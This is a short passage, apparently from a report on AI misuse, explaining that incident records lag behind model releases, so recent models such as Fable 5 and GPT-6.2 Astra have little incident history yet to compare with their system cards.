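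Finally, the incident record lags behind model releases. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which partly reflects their stronger safeguards and, for Mythos, restricted access. But Fable 5 had been continuously available to the public for only about two months by the end of the period the report covers. Cases also take time to become public, and some in the September report date from the previous December. Models released in November 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, have hardly any incident record yet to compare with their system cards.
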